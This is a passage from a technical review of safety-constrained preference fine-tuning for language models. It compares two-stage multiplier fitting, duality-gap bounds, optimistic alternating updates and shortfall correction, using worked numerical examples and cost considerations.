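- If several network policies tie at $\lambda_\Theta$, at least one of them meets the margin. The others miss it by at most $2G\sqrt{2\kappa(\lambda_\Theta)}$, because all of them are close to the same tilted policy.

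Without ties, the loop therefore removes the safety shortfall, while the single fit leaves a shortfall that depends on the network. This is the best theoretical argument for more rounds, but it assumes that each round finds the best network for the current $\lambda$. Li and colleagues point out that this training problem is non-convex and that developers solve it only approximately.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on PKU-SafeRLHF and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and report that it works well. But on Alpaca, the single fits from 2024 already came close to the requested margins. Any advantage of the loop would have to appear on a network that falls further short of those margins, or as greater helpfulness at the same measured safety.

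### A bound in terms of the worst policy

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, prove a related bound for models that translate questions into database queries. They assume that for every policy there is a network whose probabilities differ from it by at most $\nu$ in total, and whose KL penalty differs by at most $\nu$. They also assume that no reward or slack exceeds $B$ in absolute value, and that some network exceeds every margin by more than $B\nu$. If $P_\Theta$ is the best objective of any network that meets the constraints, then

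$$0 \;\le\; D_\Theta(\lambda_\Theta) - P_\Theta \;\le\; \big(\beta + B + B\,\|\lambda_\nu\|_1\big)\,\nu,$$

where $\lambda_\nu$ contains the optimal multipliers over all policies when every margin is $B\nu$ stricter, and $\|\lambda_\nu\|_1$ is their sum. The bound can be derived as follows.

1. Tighten every margin by $B\nu$ and find the best policy among all policies.
2. Choose a network within $\nu$ of it. No average score changes by more than $B\nu$, so the network meets the original margins.
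3. The network's objective is lower than that policy's by at most $(B + \beta)\nu$.
4. Tightening the margins lowered the objective by at most $B\nu\,\|\lambda_\nu\|_1$, since each multiplier is the price of its margin. Adding the two losses gives the bound.

Both sides of this gap are defined over networks, whereas the gap of Zhang and colleagues compares networks with all policies. If $\nu$ is zero, so is the gap, even though the problem is not convex in the weights. In the example with three policies, $\nu$ cannot be zero because the network cannot represent the mixture.

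The bound is hard to use with realistic values. With $\beta = 0.1$, $B = 3$ and a multiplier of 0.75, $\nu$ has to be below about 0.02 to keep the bound under 0.1. But $\nu$ covers every conceivable policy, including one that answers each question with a different meaningless string, and it's doubtful that any network gets within 0.02 of all of them. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 in this measure, and a realistic $\nu$ may well be close to that. The proof needs a good approximation only for the policy in step 1, so a more useful version would measure $\nu$ for that policy alone. The assumption as stated also allows a different network for each prompt, while step 2 needs one network for all prompts.

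Chen and colleagues' experiments don't test the bound. They report neither an estimate of $\nu$ nor a run with multipliers computed in advance. Instead, they alternated reinforcement learning steps with updates of several multipliers, and required, for example, that at least 95% of the generated queries run. In five of six comparisons, their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models answered more questions correctly than SQL-R1, a method with hand-designed rewards, did in its published results.

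### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues want to avoid the unattainable closed form and the full training run for each multiplier. Their optimistic method takes small alternating steps and bases each one on a prediction of the next. For the multiplier, the step uses twice the current slope minus the previous one. They prove that the last iterate converges to the constrained optimum when the policy can be any distribution. When the policy is a neural network, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

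A problem with two possible responses illustrates the method. The first response has reward 1 and safety score −0.7, and the second has reward 0 and safety score 0.3. Average safety must be at least zero. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a reference model that gives the first response 30% of the time, the best policy is the reference model itself. Ordinary alternating updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic ones settled.

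This example doesn't count against the two-stage method. A single parameter can represent every policy over two responses, so there is no parametrisation gap. The dual function has its minimum at $\lambda = 1$, where both responses have the same combined score. The oscillation depends on the step size. If the ordinary method updates the policy and the multiplier at the same time, a linear approximation near the optimum shows the oscillation growing by about 2% per update at the example's multiplier step of 0.6, and dying out for any multiplier step below about 0.24.

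Their language-model experiment used the Alpaca model, score models and dataset from the 2024 work. The optimistic version ended with higher reward and safety than ordinary alternating updates, but they deliberately chose step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable. They didn't compare the optimistic version with a single fit.

### Correcting a measured shortfall

Defenders of the two-stage method can accept the objection and still use the one-variable solution as a cheap starting value. After the first fit, the developer measures the model's average safety gain. If it is too low, the developer raises the requested margin by the shortfall, solves the one-variable problem again with the stored scores, and retrains. With two fits on either side of the margin, a straight line between them gives the next multiplier. In the example with B fixed, where each fit finds the best policy in the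 class, this gives:

| Fit | $\lambda$ | Average safety | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiplier for the margin of 0.5 | 1.195 | 0.12 | 1.17 |
| 2. Requested margin raised to 0.88 | 2.022 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 3. Interpolation between the two | 1.780 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Best policy in the class | 1.752 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The first model has the highest objective only because it misses the margin. The third model meets the margin with an objective 0.03 below the best available. Dual descent starting at $\lambda = 0$ with a step size of 1 produces models with average safety of −0.33, −0.09, 0.27 and 0.43, so it still misses the margin after four fits.

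Interpolation works because the safety of the best network never falls as $\lambda$ rises, which follows from the convexity of $D_\Theta$. Real training runs vary, and DPO doesn't find exactly the best network for the Lagrangian, so a developer may occasionally find that a higher multiplier gives a less safe model. If safety jumps between two nearby multipliers, there may be a duality gap, and the developer has to accept the safer side of the jump or enlarge the model class.

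The correction also covers errors not caused by the network's limits, such as those from estimating the multiplier on too few responses or fitting preferences on pairs with poor coverage, because they appear in the same measured shortfall. The shortfall is comparatively easy to measure because it requires only a plain average over the trained model's own responses, without the exponential weights that make the estimate of $\lambda^*$ unreliable at small $\beta$.

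### When another round is worth its cost

Another round on the Alpaca model takes about 15 hours on one GPU. The 95% intervals for the safety gain were roughly ±0.2 to 0.3 points, so a measured shortfall of 0.1 could easily be noise. Sampling more responses from the trained model takes much less compute than retraining it, so a developer should do that first. Another round makes sense if the shortfall remains and the margin is a firm requirement.

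A second fit is probably not worth doing if the developer chose a moderate target somewhat arbitrarily. A correction of 0.2 points on the learned safety score may be smaller than the score's own error. Repeated rounds can make this error worse, because each increase in $\lambda$ favours responses that the safety model overrates. With PeCAN, the developer can't measure the shortfall without new human labels.

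More rounds also can't recover the helpfulness lost by using a limited network. In the example with B fixed, the best policy in the class has an objective of 0.61, compared with 0.90 over all policies, and no choice of $\lambda$ changes that. A higher LoRA rank or full fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

A second fit is most informative when the first has gone badly wrong. Niu and colleagues found that MoCAN hardly changed two recent chat models. A developer who gets this result could retrain once with a much larger multiplier $\lambda$. If average safety rises, the first multiplier was too small and further rounds can correct it. If average safety doesn't change, the cause is more likely to be the training pairs, the training settings or the network, and a search over $\lambda$ would only repeat the result.
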